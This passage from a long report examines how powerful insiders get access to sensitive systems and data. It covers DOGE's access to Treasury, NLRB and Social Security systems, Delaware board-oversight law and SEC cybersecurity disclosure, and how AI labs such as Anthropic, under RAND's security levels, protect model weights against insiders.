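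Even an active inspector general may depend on the official's cooperation. Hegseth declined an interview and did not hand over his personal phone. Messages in the chat had been set to auto-delete, so the Pentagon's inspector general had to rely partly on the copy published by The Atlantic. That copy existed only because Waltz had added the wrong person to the chat.

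## The DOGE teams and federal IT security in 2025

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a White House programme that placed small teams in federal agencies to cut spending and modernise technology. President Trump created it by executive order on 20 January 2025, and Elon Musk was its public leader until that May. Unlike Petraeus or Clinton, most DOGE staff held no high office, and some were engineers who had joined the government only days earlier. But they had the president's backing, so agency staff had to decide whether the usual security rules applied to them.

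The order renamed an existing technology unit as the US DOGE Service. It required each agency to form a DOGE team of at least four people, including an engineer and a lawyer. Agency heads had to give the US DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and IT systems. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), also required that access be consistent with law and that DOGE follow "rigorous data protection standards". It set aside earlier executive orders and regulations that blocked this access, but only those that a president can change directly. A president can't repeal a statute by executive order, so DOGE had no written exemption from the security and privacy laws that Congress had passed.

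In March a second order, the White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025), gave agency heads 30 days to rescind or change, as far as the law allowed, internal guidance that hindered sharing unclassified data.

### The usual rules for access

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires each agency to run a security programme and follow NIST's standards. Before a new employee can use a sensitive system, the agency should screen the person's background, provide any required training and have the person sign its rules of behaviour. The system's managers then approve only the access the job requires, and the system logs what the person does. Before the agency puts data on a new system, a senior official must accept the remaining risks in writing.

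The Privacy Act of 1974 also lets an agency's employees see personal records without the subject's consent only if they need them for their duties. Much of the litigation over DOGE was about whether its team members were employees of the agencies and how specific their need for the records had to be.

### The Treasury's payment systems

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate but Weaknesses and Deficiencies Exist* (2026). David Lebryk, the career official who oversaw the bureau, left at the end of January 2025 after a dispute over DOGE's access to the bureau's payment systems.

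At first, the Treasury's DOGE team had only two members. Thomas Krause led it while remaining chief executive of a large software company. Marko Elez, its engineer, had worked at SpaceX and X, two of Musk's companies. Judge Jeannette Vargas, who heard a lawsuit by 19 states, describes their access in *Opinion and Order* (2025).

The bureau's career staff wrote a four-to-six-week plan to give the team access to source code and databases across the payment systems, and the Treasury secretary approved it. They also added safeguards. Elez could connect only through a bureau laptop that recorded his activity. He was supposed to be able to read payment data but not change it. He could edit copies of the source code only in a separate environment, and he couldn't publish anything from there to the live systems. Krause had no account of his own and could only watch while a bureau employee used the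 system.

Several of these limits held. GAO's April 2026 audit, *Department of Government Efficiency*, found that the laptop could not run unauthorised software and that it blocked a USB device Elez tried to connect. GAO calls him "employee B", but the job title and dates match the court record. GAO could not establish why he tried to connect the device, though doing so did not in itself break the rules.

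The steps that required someone to make an appointee wait worked less well. GAO examined 14 controls, one of which turned out not to apply, and found that the bureau had fully implemented five of the other 13. It had fully implemented none of the five that covered granting and ending access. Elez had an interim clearance, but his background investigation was unfinished. He also never completed the required security training or signed the rules of behaviour. Staff normally sign these rules before they get a laptop, so when security officials saw that he had one, they assumed he had signed. They discovered the mistake and asked for his signature on 6 February. He resigned the same day, after The Wall Street Journal linked him to racist social media posts.

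The most widely reported failure was that Elez briefly had permission to change data in one payment system. In February 2025 Vargas called this perhaps the most troubling part of the process, and believed the bureau had discovered the error only on the day Elez resigned. The 2026 audits give a less alarming account. An administrator granted the permission on 31 January and the bureau removed it the next day, before Elez first used the system on 5 February. The requester had amended the request several times, and the last version included write access, so the administrator had some reason to grant it.

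An email that Elez sent on 30 January did more actual harm. Krause had forwarded him a spreadsheet of payments by the US Agency for International Development to more than 350 named people, and Elez sent it to two DOGE staff at another agency without the required approval. He protected the file with a password but put the password in the same email. The bureau's software did not block the message because it mainly checked for personal data sent outside the federal government. Staff found the email while examining his laptop after he had left. Officials considered the risk low because the file contained no Social Security numbers or addresses.

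The two audits reach different verdicts. GAO chose controls for managing powerful users and checked how they were applied to one man. The inspector general looked at users in general and judged the access controls "generally adequate", because the bureau had followed its procedures for 19 of 20 users. The exception was an employee who had skipped the normal onboarding process, and whose details match Elez's. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a well-connected user and ordinary ones at the same organisation. It suggests that the procedures worked for almost everyone but failed for the person who arrived with political backing. One exception is too few to prove that his backing was the cause, especially since he was an employee of the wider department and the bureau had designed its process for its own staff.

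Krause's access left less evidence. The bureau told GAO that it could not list the systems he had seen, because the logs recorded only the employees who had operated them for him. The *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026), sent that July, criticises this gap. Having employees operate the systems prevents an outsider from acting alone, but someone has to record what the outsider asks to see. Twitter's staff had used a similar arrangement to narrow Musk's order on access for journalists.

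On 13 February Krause took over the duties of Lebryk's former post, which oversees the bureau. The staff who had written the limits on his access now worked for him, but a court had already barred the team from the payment data.

Neither audit reports that anyone ordered staff to drop a control. Vargas blamed the failures on haste, writing that "inexplicable urgency" had made a "chaotic and haphazard" start almost certain. The government's lawyers said the president's orders were urgent, but she noted that the order creating DOGE had given agencies 30 days just to form their teams. On 21 February she ruled that the Treasury had probably acted arbitrarily, which federal administrative law forbids, and continued the ban on the team's access. She credited the career staff with doing their best and said the government had rebutted an early allegation that DOGE might be feeding payment data into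 an outside AI system.

Vargas offered to reconsider once the Treasury had fixed its process. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*, she allowed a new DOGE engineer, Ryan Wunderly, access on 11 April, after the Treasury showed that it had vetted and trained him. In May she allowed other team members access on the same conditions. DOGE could therefore work under the ordinary controls, though the dispute had kept the team out of the systems for two months.

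### The National Labor Relations Board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) handles disputes between unions and employers, and in early 2025 it had a complaint pending against SpaceX. Its files can include the names of workers who want to form a union and companies' confidential business information. The account of what DOGE did there comes mainly from Daniel Berulis, an engineer who worked on the board's cloud systems. In April 2025, his lawyers sent the Senate Intelligence Committee and a federal whistleblower office his account, Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

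Berulis alleges that in early March DOGE staff demanded accounts with the highest level of access to the board's cloud systems. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, reports that these accounts were to be exempt from network logging and that their holders would be able to hide, redirect or delete the logs. Neither Berulis nor his boss had such rights. If this is true, DOGE's request went further than anything auditors found at the Treasury.

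Berulis heard about the demand secondhand, from colleagues, according to NPR's (2025) summary of its reporting. One of them had proposed setting up the accounts so that their activity could be traced. According to the disclosure, the reply was that IT staff should stay out of DOGE's way.

He had more direct evidence of what happened next, having seen about 10 gigabytes of data leave the board's network and found monitoring tools switched off and logs missing. He also reported that someone using a Russian internet address had tried to log in to one of the new accounts with the correct password. A rule against foreign logins blocked the attempt, so at least one control was still working. He says his superiors then told his team to drop a planned report to the government's cyber-incident responders, and that someone later taped a threatening note to his door with drone photographs of him.

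A jump in outgoing traffic shows that data left, but not what the data was or who sent it. The missing logs might have shown both. Their absence is suspicious, but without them Berulis can't prove that DOGE took the files, and he told NPR that he did not know what its staff were doing with the data.

An NLRB spokesman denied Berulis's account, saying that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to the agency's systems and that the agency had looked into his concerns and found no breach. NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) reports that internal documents supported Berulis and that 11 technical experts had reviewed his evidence. After the article appeared, a White House spokeswoman praised DOGE's openness about its work across the government, "including the NLRB". Her statement seems to conflict with the agency's denial, although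 she did not say that DOGE had used the board's systems in March. Berulis's main allegations remain disputed.

### Social Security

The Social Security Administration (SSA) holds personal data on nearly everyone in the United States. Michelle King, its acting commissioner, resigned in February 2025 after refusing to give DOGE the data it wanted. Her replacement, Leland Dudek, was a mid-level official whom the agency had recently put on leave for helping DOGE without permission. Other staff almost certainly knew what had happened to both of them.

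Unions sued, and on 20 March Judge Ellen Hollander barred the DOGE team from systems containing personal data, as FedScoop reported. The Supreme Court lifted her later injunction on 6 June. Four days later John Solly, a DOGE engineer at the SSA, called a career employee about copying the Numident database to a cloud server, according to a press report excerpted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Put Critical Social Security Data at Risk, Whistle-Blower Says*. Numident contains the information people give when applying for a Social Security number, such as their place of birth and parents' names.

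Charles Borges, the SSA's chief data officer, made the project public in August. The Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) alleges that the server held a live copy of the full database, apparently without security oversight from the SSA or any tracking of who had used it. Borges's job required him to know everyone who had access to the agency's data, but he learned of the copy from other people's reports. He complained that without audits the agency couldn't know whether anyone had stolen the data. Newser's *Social Security Whistleblower Goes After DOGE* notes that he did not claim anyone had. The SSA replied that the server was part of a long-established environment, cut off from the internet and overseen by its security team.

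An internal assessment had rated the project "high risk", but Aram Moghaddassi, the chief information officer, approved it in July. "I have determined the business need is higher than the security risk," he wrote. A senior official is supposed to make that judgement, and the decision was better than a quiet order to an engineer in that it was documented and had a named approver. However, Moghaddassi had come to the agency through DOGE, and DOGE staff wanted the project. Segregation of duties would have required someone with no stake in the project to make the decision.

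Borges resigned within days of his disclosure. The Jackpot's *Social Security Whistleblower Quits After Saying Americans' Data Was Compromised* reports that he had asked for information about possible violations of federal law.

### What the government later admitted

On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what it and the SSA had told Hollander ten months earlier. Its notice is attached to a letter from the unions' lawyer, Swift (2026), in *AFSCME v. SSA*. The corrected facts are the strongest in the Social Security case because the government admitted them against its own interest. The table compares the original statements with the corrections.

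| March 2025 statement | January 2026 correction |
|---|---|
| The SSA had revoked the team's access to personal data as of 24 March | One member searched Numident that morning, four days after the judge's order |
| DOGE's central office had never had access to the SSA's record systems | The SSA still says this is true, but a team member had copied a senior DOGE adviser on an email with a locked file, probably listing about 1,000 people |
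| A list of the systems the team could use | The list was incomplete |
| The team's overall goal was to detect fraud and waste | One member had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn state election results |
| The SSA continuously monitored its network | Team members had shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company whose servers the SSA had not approved for this |

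The last row reveals the most about detection. The data sharing ran from 7 to 17 March, and Michael Russo, then the chief information officer, described the monitoring in a sworn statement on 12 March. The SSA maintains that his statement was accurate, but it learned of the sharing only from a review of records it obtained in October 2025 or later. It still can't tell what the team sent to Cloudflare or whether the data is still there. It also hasn't been able to open the locked file and doesn't know whether the DOGE adviser received the password.

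The SSA found no evidence that anyone had given its data to the political group. It discovered the agreement in November 2025, during a review unrelated to the lawsuit. No one outside the team seems to have known about the agreement, which had not gone through the agency's data-sharing procedures. In December the agency referred the matter twice to a federal office that enforces limits on political activity by government employees. *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the referrals concerned two employees.

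The SSA also restored some access while the judge's order was in force. On 26 March it gave a team member access to ten sets of personal data, then withdrew that access a week later. According to the logs, the person never searched the data. From April to June another account had access to personal data through a call-centre system, and the agency does not know whether anyone looked at it. The agency had told both users about the court order beforehand, so it was relying on them to comply.

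Vladeck, a law professor, counts six material misrepresentations in the notice. The SSA says it believed each statement at the time. If so, its leaders gave a court assurances about the team without knowing what the team was doing.

### The president's authority and the courts

The administration argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who may choose who carries out his policies inside the agencies. It said the team members were agency employees who needed the data to find fraud and modernise old systems. Krause cited GAO reports that had long urged agencies to use data better against fraud. On this view, career staff who blocked the teams were obstructing an elected president, much as an engineer might wrongly refuse a chief executive's lawful instruction.

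Opponents replied that Congress had passed laws restricting access to personal data, and that a general wish to find fraud did not mean the teams needed everyone's records. Hollander agreed, calling the search at the SSA a fishing expedition.

Several other judges, in Washington, refused to issue emergency orders against the administration in similar cases. Vargas herself rejected the states' constitutional claims and found that the Privacy Act did not clearly forbid Krause and Elez from seeing payment data, since nobody had shown that they weren't Treasury employees. In August 2025 a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit appeals court threw out an injunction in another case covering the Treasury and two other agencies. An appeals opinion quoted by the blogger Lambert found "a decent degree of granularity" in some of the stated reasons for access, including Krause's.

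In June, the Supreme Court allowed the SSA to give its DOGE team access while the lawsuit continued, over the objections of three justices. The order was temporary and did not finally decide whether the access was lawful, though Fox 5 NY's *DOGE officials copied millions of Social Security numbers, whistleblower says* (2025) describes it simply as a ruling that DOGE could use the agency's systems.

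The lawsuits were mostly about who could see the data. Even if the administration was right about that, a person entitled to read a database has no evident need to send it through an unapproved server or use an account that leaves no log. The same distinction between the right to see information and how it is handled applied to Pete Hegseth's Signal messages.

The Supreme Court also ruled seven months before the government corrected the record. The Fourth Circuit had heard the SSA case in September 2025 but had not yet decided it when Swift told the court that the new facts contradicted or cast doubt on the government's arguments. DOGE had disbanded by March 2026, when the *Brief for State Appellees* (2026) argued that the government's appeal in the Treasury case had become moot.

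## What boards must oversee and what they can see

A company's board can dismiss the chief executive, so it is the natural place to report a leader who misuses access. Delaware law requires directors to try to stay informed about serious problems, and federal rules require public companies to describe how their boards oversee cybersecurity. Neither clearly requires a board to find out which systems the chief executive can open.

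### The Caremark duty

Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what directors owe their shareholders. The leading case on oversight involved Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise employees. The judge considered their claims extremely weak and approved a modest settlement, but he also wrote in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996) that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that brings them timely and accurate information.

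Allen left the level of detail to the directors and accepted that even a sensible system will miss things. He thought directors should be liable only for something like an "utter failure to attempt" to set one up, partly because a harsher test would discourage qualified people from serving.

He also interpreted an earlier Delaware case to mean that directors may assume employees are honest unless they have grounds to suspect deception. A board that has never asked about the chief executive's downloads is therefore probably within the law. Auditors, by contrast, must test for management override under their profession's rules.

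The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's reasoning in 2006, as the online casebook H2O's *Stone v. Ritter* explains. That case concerned a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees had not reported suspicious transactions. The court described two ways for directors to breach the duty:

- They completely fail to set up any reporting system or controls.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so they don't hear about problems that need their attention.

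Both require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Careless oversight isn't enough. Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. The bank's directors won because they had set up a compliance programme and received reports on it.

### Blue Bell's ice cream

Blue Bell Creameries makes ice cream and little else. In 2015, an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in its products killed three people, and a shareholder sued. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in the case, recounts allegations that managers received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but that the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The directors allegedly did hear good news, such as the positive results of an outside sanitation audit.

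The directors replied that regulators inspected the factories, that staff had safety manuals, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine found this insufficient because the inspections and manuals informed managers, not directors, and managers at any company will mention some operational issue at a board meeting. He held that a board must try to set up its own system for monitoring the company's central compliance risks, and that food safety was "mission critical" at a company that sells only ice cream.

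The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. The trial ended in late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described it as the first trial of a Caremark claim and predicted that the directors would win because bad faith is so hard to prove, although their testimony about the reporting system had drawn some skepticism from the court.

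If most of a company's value lies in one file, shareholders could argue that protecting it is mission critical too. The board would then need some regular way to hear about security. But a quarterly presentation on phishing and software updates might be enough, even if it never mentioned the chief executive's access, because Strine asked only whether the board had tried to set up a system, not how well it worked.

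### Marriott and SolarWinds

Delaware judges have twice dismissed Caremark claims against the directors of companies that suffered major hacks. The first case concerned Marriott, which bought a rival hotel company, Starwood, in 2016. Intruders were already in Starwood's reservation system, and Marriott did not discover them until 2018. The breach exposed the records of up to 500 million guests.

In October 2021 Vice Chancellor Lori Will called cybersecurity an increasingly central compliance risk that deserves the board's attention. But she found that Marriott's shareholders had not shown that its directors knowingly let the company break the law or deliberately ignored warnings. The directors had received regular briefings on cybersecurity and had brought in outside consultants, and Will distinguished a flawed effort from a deliberate failure to act.

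In December 2020, SolarWinds, which sells network management software, discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update that up to 18,000 customers installed. Shareholders sued, alleging that neither of the two board committees responsible for cybersecurity had reported to the full board on it in the roughly two years before the attack. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the case in September 2022 because he thought the reporting was poor but did not amount to bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision the next year.

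Glasscock also doubted that the Caremark duty covers business risks that don't involve the company breaking a law. That limit would make the duty harder to apply to a leader's misuse of access. A chief executive who takes home a customer database may put the company in breach of privacy law. One who takes its secret formula may be committing a crime, but the company is the victim, so directors who fail to prevent the theft have not let the company break the law.

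### Officers, and a search of the chief executive's email

In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers, the senior executives who run a company, have a duty of oversight, like directors. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's, accusing him of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself. Laster wrote that officers must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upward. They might also have to report an especially egregious warning sign outside their areas. He dismissed the whole suit that March after finding that the directors had responded to the problem, but his ruling on officers remains influential.

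A head of security who discovers that the chief executive has secretly copied a sensitive file therefore has a good argument for going to the board. A nervous subordinate can cite the duty, much as Twitter's staff could cite the FTC's order. However, the duty applies to officers, and the person who first sees the log of the copying is more likely to be an engineer.

McDonald's also investigated its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, and its board dismissed him in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee. A search of his phone had found no other such relationships. The company later alleged that an anonymous tip led it to search its servers in 2020, where it found explicit photographs of women, some of them employees, that he had emailed from his work account and deleted from his phone. The first investigators had not searched the servers. Easterbrook settled in 2021 by returning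 more than $105 million.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

The notable oversight rulings of these two years concerned other risks, but they are relevant to what happens when warnings do or don't reach the board.

Teligent, a drug company that went bankrupt, had failed to comply with Food and Drug Administration rules, a risk central to its business, as Bonadurer explains in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. In September 2025 the court dismissed claims that the directors had ignored warnings, but let a claim that they lacked an adequate reporting system go forward, according to the law firm Sidley (2026). The directors' ignorance thus protected them from the claims about warnings but supported the claim about reporting. The court also let some claims proceed against two officers, whose internal messages suggested they knew of the problems. Reed Smith's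 *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Another Caremark Claim to Proceed* reports that two such suits survived within a month and suggests that the court's approach may be changing.

In a case about overdraft fees at the bank Regions, the judge treated a draft whistleblower complaint by the bank's former deputy general counsel as a warning sign, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action*. By that reasoning, the long report that Peiter Zatko sent to Twitter and two of its directors would probably also count as a warning sign.

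A token response may not protect directors either. Hanley's *Board Oversight Failures Over Alleged Workplace Sexual Misconduct* describes a January 2026 decision about eXp, a property brokerage. The court refused to dismiss claims against an executive and the directors over their response to sexual misconduct allegations. It reasoned that responses are not sufficient if they were "nominal" and accompanied "a campaign of concealment", as quoted in Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability*. The law is unsettled, because a decision a few months earlier had rejected that type of claim, according to The D&O Diary's *Board Failed to Respond to Sexual Misconduct “Red Flags”*.

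Boeing's directors created an aerospace safety committee after two fatal crashes, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). Shareholders sued after a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft in flight in January 2024, and Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. Boeing's own lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, summarise her ruling as holding that directors are not liable if they reasonably believe they are fulfilling their oversight duties. Another post there, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, describes this view of liability as narrower than that in other recent decisions.

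### The SEC's disclosure rules

In July 2023 the SEC adopted two cybersecurity requirements for public companies. The first requires a company to disclose a material incident within four business days of judging it material. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that judgement without unreasonable delay, and the US attorney general can postpone disclosure for national security or public safety. The second requirement, Item 106, requires a company to describe in its annual report how it manages cybersecurity risks, how its board oversees and hears about them, and what role managers play.

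The four business days start when the company judges the incident material. If a chief executive copied a file in January, someone noticed in October, and the company decided on a Tuesday that the copying was material, it would have until the following Monday to tell investors.

The copying might not count as an incident. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five financial trade associations, quotes the SEC's definition of an incident as "an unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises a company's systems or information. A chief executive usually has permission to open the file, and may also have authority to permit the copying. The company could reasonably argue that permission to read a file doesn't include permission to take it to a competitor. Levandowski had a valid login at Google, but no permission to take the files to a new business. Still, managers usually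 make this judgement first, and they may work for the person who did the copying.

Item 106 makes companies explain how the board learns about cybersecurity, but a company can comply by saying that its head of security briefs a committee every quarter. The SIFMA letter says that companies' descriptions have become very similar and give investors little useful information, and it asks the SEC to repeal both requirements. It argues that detailed disclosures can help attackers, for example by showing which officers to impersonate. That is a good reason not to publish a list of the chief executive's accounts, but it doesn't justify withholding the list from directors. The letter also argues that banks already report confidentially to their supervisors, which is less persuasive for a software company that has no such supervisor.

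The rules appear to remain in force as of late 2026, but SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106 to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices" (Mondaq, *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*). In May 2026 the SEC proposed what it called the most significant overhaul of company reporting in two decades (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Morrison & Foerster Discuss SEC Proposal Scaling Back Executive Compensation Disclosure*). It is unclear whether that proposal would affect Item 106. Another proposal, in November, concerns executive pay (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements*, 2026).

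### Reports that pass through the people they describe

Directors of a large company meet perhaps six or eight times a year and can't read its raw records, so they rely on managers' summaries. The head of security typically reports to a technology chief or the chief executive. A draft for the board may pass through both executives and the company's lawyers, any of whom can shorten it. This is usually sensible, but it lets leaders remove anything about themselves. Zatko alleges that Twitter's chief executive ordered misleading security papers to be sent to the risk committee.

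Accounting has partly solved this problem. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom disclosed its fraud. The act made the audit committees of listed companies responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, and required committee members to be independent of management. The table compares the rules for US listed companies with the usual arrangements for cybersecurity.

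| | Financial reporting | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the outside examiner | The audit committee, by law | Usually managers |
| Private meetings with internal reviewers | The New York Stock Exchange requires them with internal audit | The board can choose to hold them |
| Confidential complaints by staff | The audit committee must set up a channel for accounting and auditing concerns | No equivalent general rule |
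| Directors' expertise | The company must disclose whether the audit committee has a financial expert | The SEC proposed a similar disclosure in 2022, then dropped it |

A quarterly private meeting with the audit committee is particularly useful because the internal auditor doesn't have to ask for it. Asking to see the committee alone signals that something is wrong, and the chief executive will want to know what. Directors could give the head of security the same regular meeting without waiting for a new rule, and many boards already assign cybersecurity to the audit committee.

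Some regulators require more direct reporting. New York's financial regulator, for example, requires the head of security at most firms it licenses to report to the board in writing at least once a year, but the rule doesn't specifically require the report to cover the chief executive's access.

### A one-page report on leadership access

A useful report would cover the few people whose access nobody below them is likely to question. The company that sells booking software to vets now has 500 employees, and its quarterly report might look like this.

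| Item | Entry | A director's question |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts held | The founder has an administrator account on the customer database, last used in March. Her phone number can reset the root password. | Does she need either? |
| Exceptions granted | The finance chief may use an unmanaged tablet until 30 September. The head of security approved it. | Has the exception ended? |
| Emergency uses | The founder used the sealed credential at 11 p.m. on 14 August. Stated reason: login failure. | Did anyone else notice the failure? |
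| Large copies | The emergency account copied the customer database at 11:40 p.m. on 14 August. | Where is the copy now? |
| Changes to logs or alerts | None | Who checked? |
| Reviewer | A security firm hired by the audit committee | Did it see the original logs? |

The emergency use needs an explanation because the copying followed 40 minutes later. Without the copying, it would look harmless, since login systems do fail at night. There may be a good explanation, such as a backup before a risky repair.

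The reviewer should take the list of accounts directly from the systems, because a list that the founder's staff compile from memory could omit the recovery phone number. The report should also cover assistants who log in for a leader, because otherwise the founder's downloads could appear under someone else's name. The committee should receive the reviewer's version at the same time as the founder, who should be able to add comments.

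Lawyers may object that the report would create evidence for a lawsuit, but that is a poor reason for directors not to ask for it. Under Caremark, a director who reads about the 14 August copying and ignores it is in a worse legal position than one who never heard of it, so directors have some reason to want a reporting system that exists but leaves out anything awkward. But a director who gets an answer, records it and follows up is doing what the duty requires, and the Boeing and Marriott rulings suggest that courts will forgive an honest effort that falls short.

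By the time the committee reads the report, the copy could be three months old, so the report can't replace immediate alerts to a director. It would still help the committee check whether those alerts arrived.

### Founders who control the votes

Directors are less able to act on such a report if the founder can replace them. Many founders hold shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 100 of a company's 1,000 shares and each of her shares carries ten votes, she has 1,000 votes to everyone else's 900. In Delaware, whoever holds a majority of the votes can generally remove directors without giving a reason, and can often do so in writing without a meeting. Directors on a staggered board, who serve overlapping terms of several years, are usually harder to remove.

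Directors must act in the company's interest, whoever elected them. Delaware courts don't assume that directors will obey a controlling shareholder. Martha Stewart held about 94% of the votes in her media company, but in 2004 the Delaware Supreme Court declined to infer from this that the company's directors could not fairly decide whether to sue her.

Personal loyalty can compromise a director's impartiality even when the director has disagreed with the executive before. At Blue Bell, the chief executive's father hired W.J. Rankin as his assistant in 1981 and promoted him to chief financial officer five years later. Rankin later joined the board, and the family led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. Rankin had once voted differently from the chief executive on whether to split the roles of chief executive and chairman. Strine still doubted that Rankin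 could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive, because suing someone is a much more serious step than voting against him. A director who argues with the founder about strategy might similarly hesitate to accuse her of taking the customer database.

Directors who lose such an argument can resign. If a director of a US public company resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must disclose the resignation and any letter the director writes about it. A private company has no such obligation, so its other shareholders and customers may never learn why the director left.

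## What AI labs and regulators say about access to model weights

Someone who copies a frontier AI model's weights can use the model without paying to train it and without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

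Weights are also easier to guard than a lab's other secrets. A model's architecture, its basic design, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many researchers need to know it. The weights take up terabytes, and most work on a model doesn't require a full copy.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases are Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak seems to have involved hacking. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers before it appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

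### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, provided the security scale that labs and policymakers still use. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two insider-threat specialists.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures against insiders |
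|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic access limits and an access log |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Insiders are outside the threat model, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at this level |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Fewer people with access, approval by several people, staff who monitor sensitive uses |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Logs protected in hardware, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
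| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, and limits that stop even approved people from taking out large amounts of data |

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve.

"Everyone" at level 5 presumably includes the chief executive, but the benchmarks explicitly mention executives only as people who need protection. Level 4 comes closest to addressing powerful insiders. It calls for vetting investors and others in positions of influence, and for a security team that doesn't have to compromise when other stakeholders object.

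The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. To ease this conflict, RAND suggests letting staff work with a model through software that makes copying it difficult. Hundreds of people at a lab could then use the weights without most of them being able to take them.

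RAND later turned to how anyone could make labs meet such a standard. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They outline four options for AI:

- a law with inspections and penalties
- security conditions for selling AI to the federal government
- certification by an industry body
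- self-regulation with government help

They expect the law to achieve the most security with the heaviest burden, and self-regulation to achieve the least security with the lightest burden. The Security Level 5 Task Force, a separate group of specialists, works on the technical side of how a lab could reach RAND's highest security level.

### Who counts as an insider at Anthropic

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, set a security standard, ASL-3, for models that could, for example, help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic promised that such models would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and its list of attackers included "internal employees".

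A footnote limited that promise to "basic" insiders, who had no standing or temporary access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who had standing access or could request temporary access.

The division therefore depends on access, not skill. A skilled hacker in the accounts department counts as a basic insider, while a researcher with access counts as a sophisticated one even if they know only a single copying command. Anthony Levandowski could get into Google's server by emailing its administrator, so he would have counted as sophisticated, and a promise like this would not have covered him.

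Under the footnote, the promise didn't apply to a chief executive who could request access. Otherwise, the chief executive was an employee like any other, and the controls were supposed to work. The policy didn't specify whether Anthropic's own leaders could request access.

Earlier versions had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard eight days after the change, when it released Claude Opus 4, so it never had to meet the broader promise. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change by saying that the company's main worry about weapons was large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that the few employees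 who might be capable of theft did not change the risk much.

This argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the file, but much weaker if the thief publishes it, as happened with LLaMA, because a single employee could then give everyone an unguarded model.

Anthropic has since changed its explanation for leaving these insiders out of scope. In 2025 it said that the risk did not warrant protection against them. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it said that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". A security blogger who read the next report writes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) that these insiders were still out of scope and that, by Anthropic's account, no frontier developer currently meets the bar for defending against them.

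### Executives of the cloud companies

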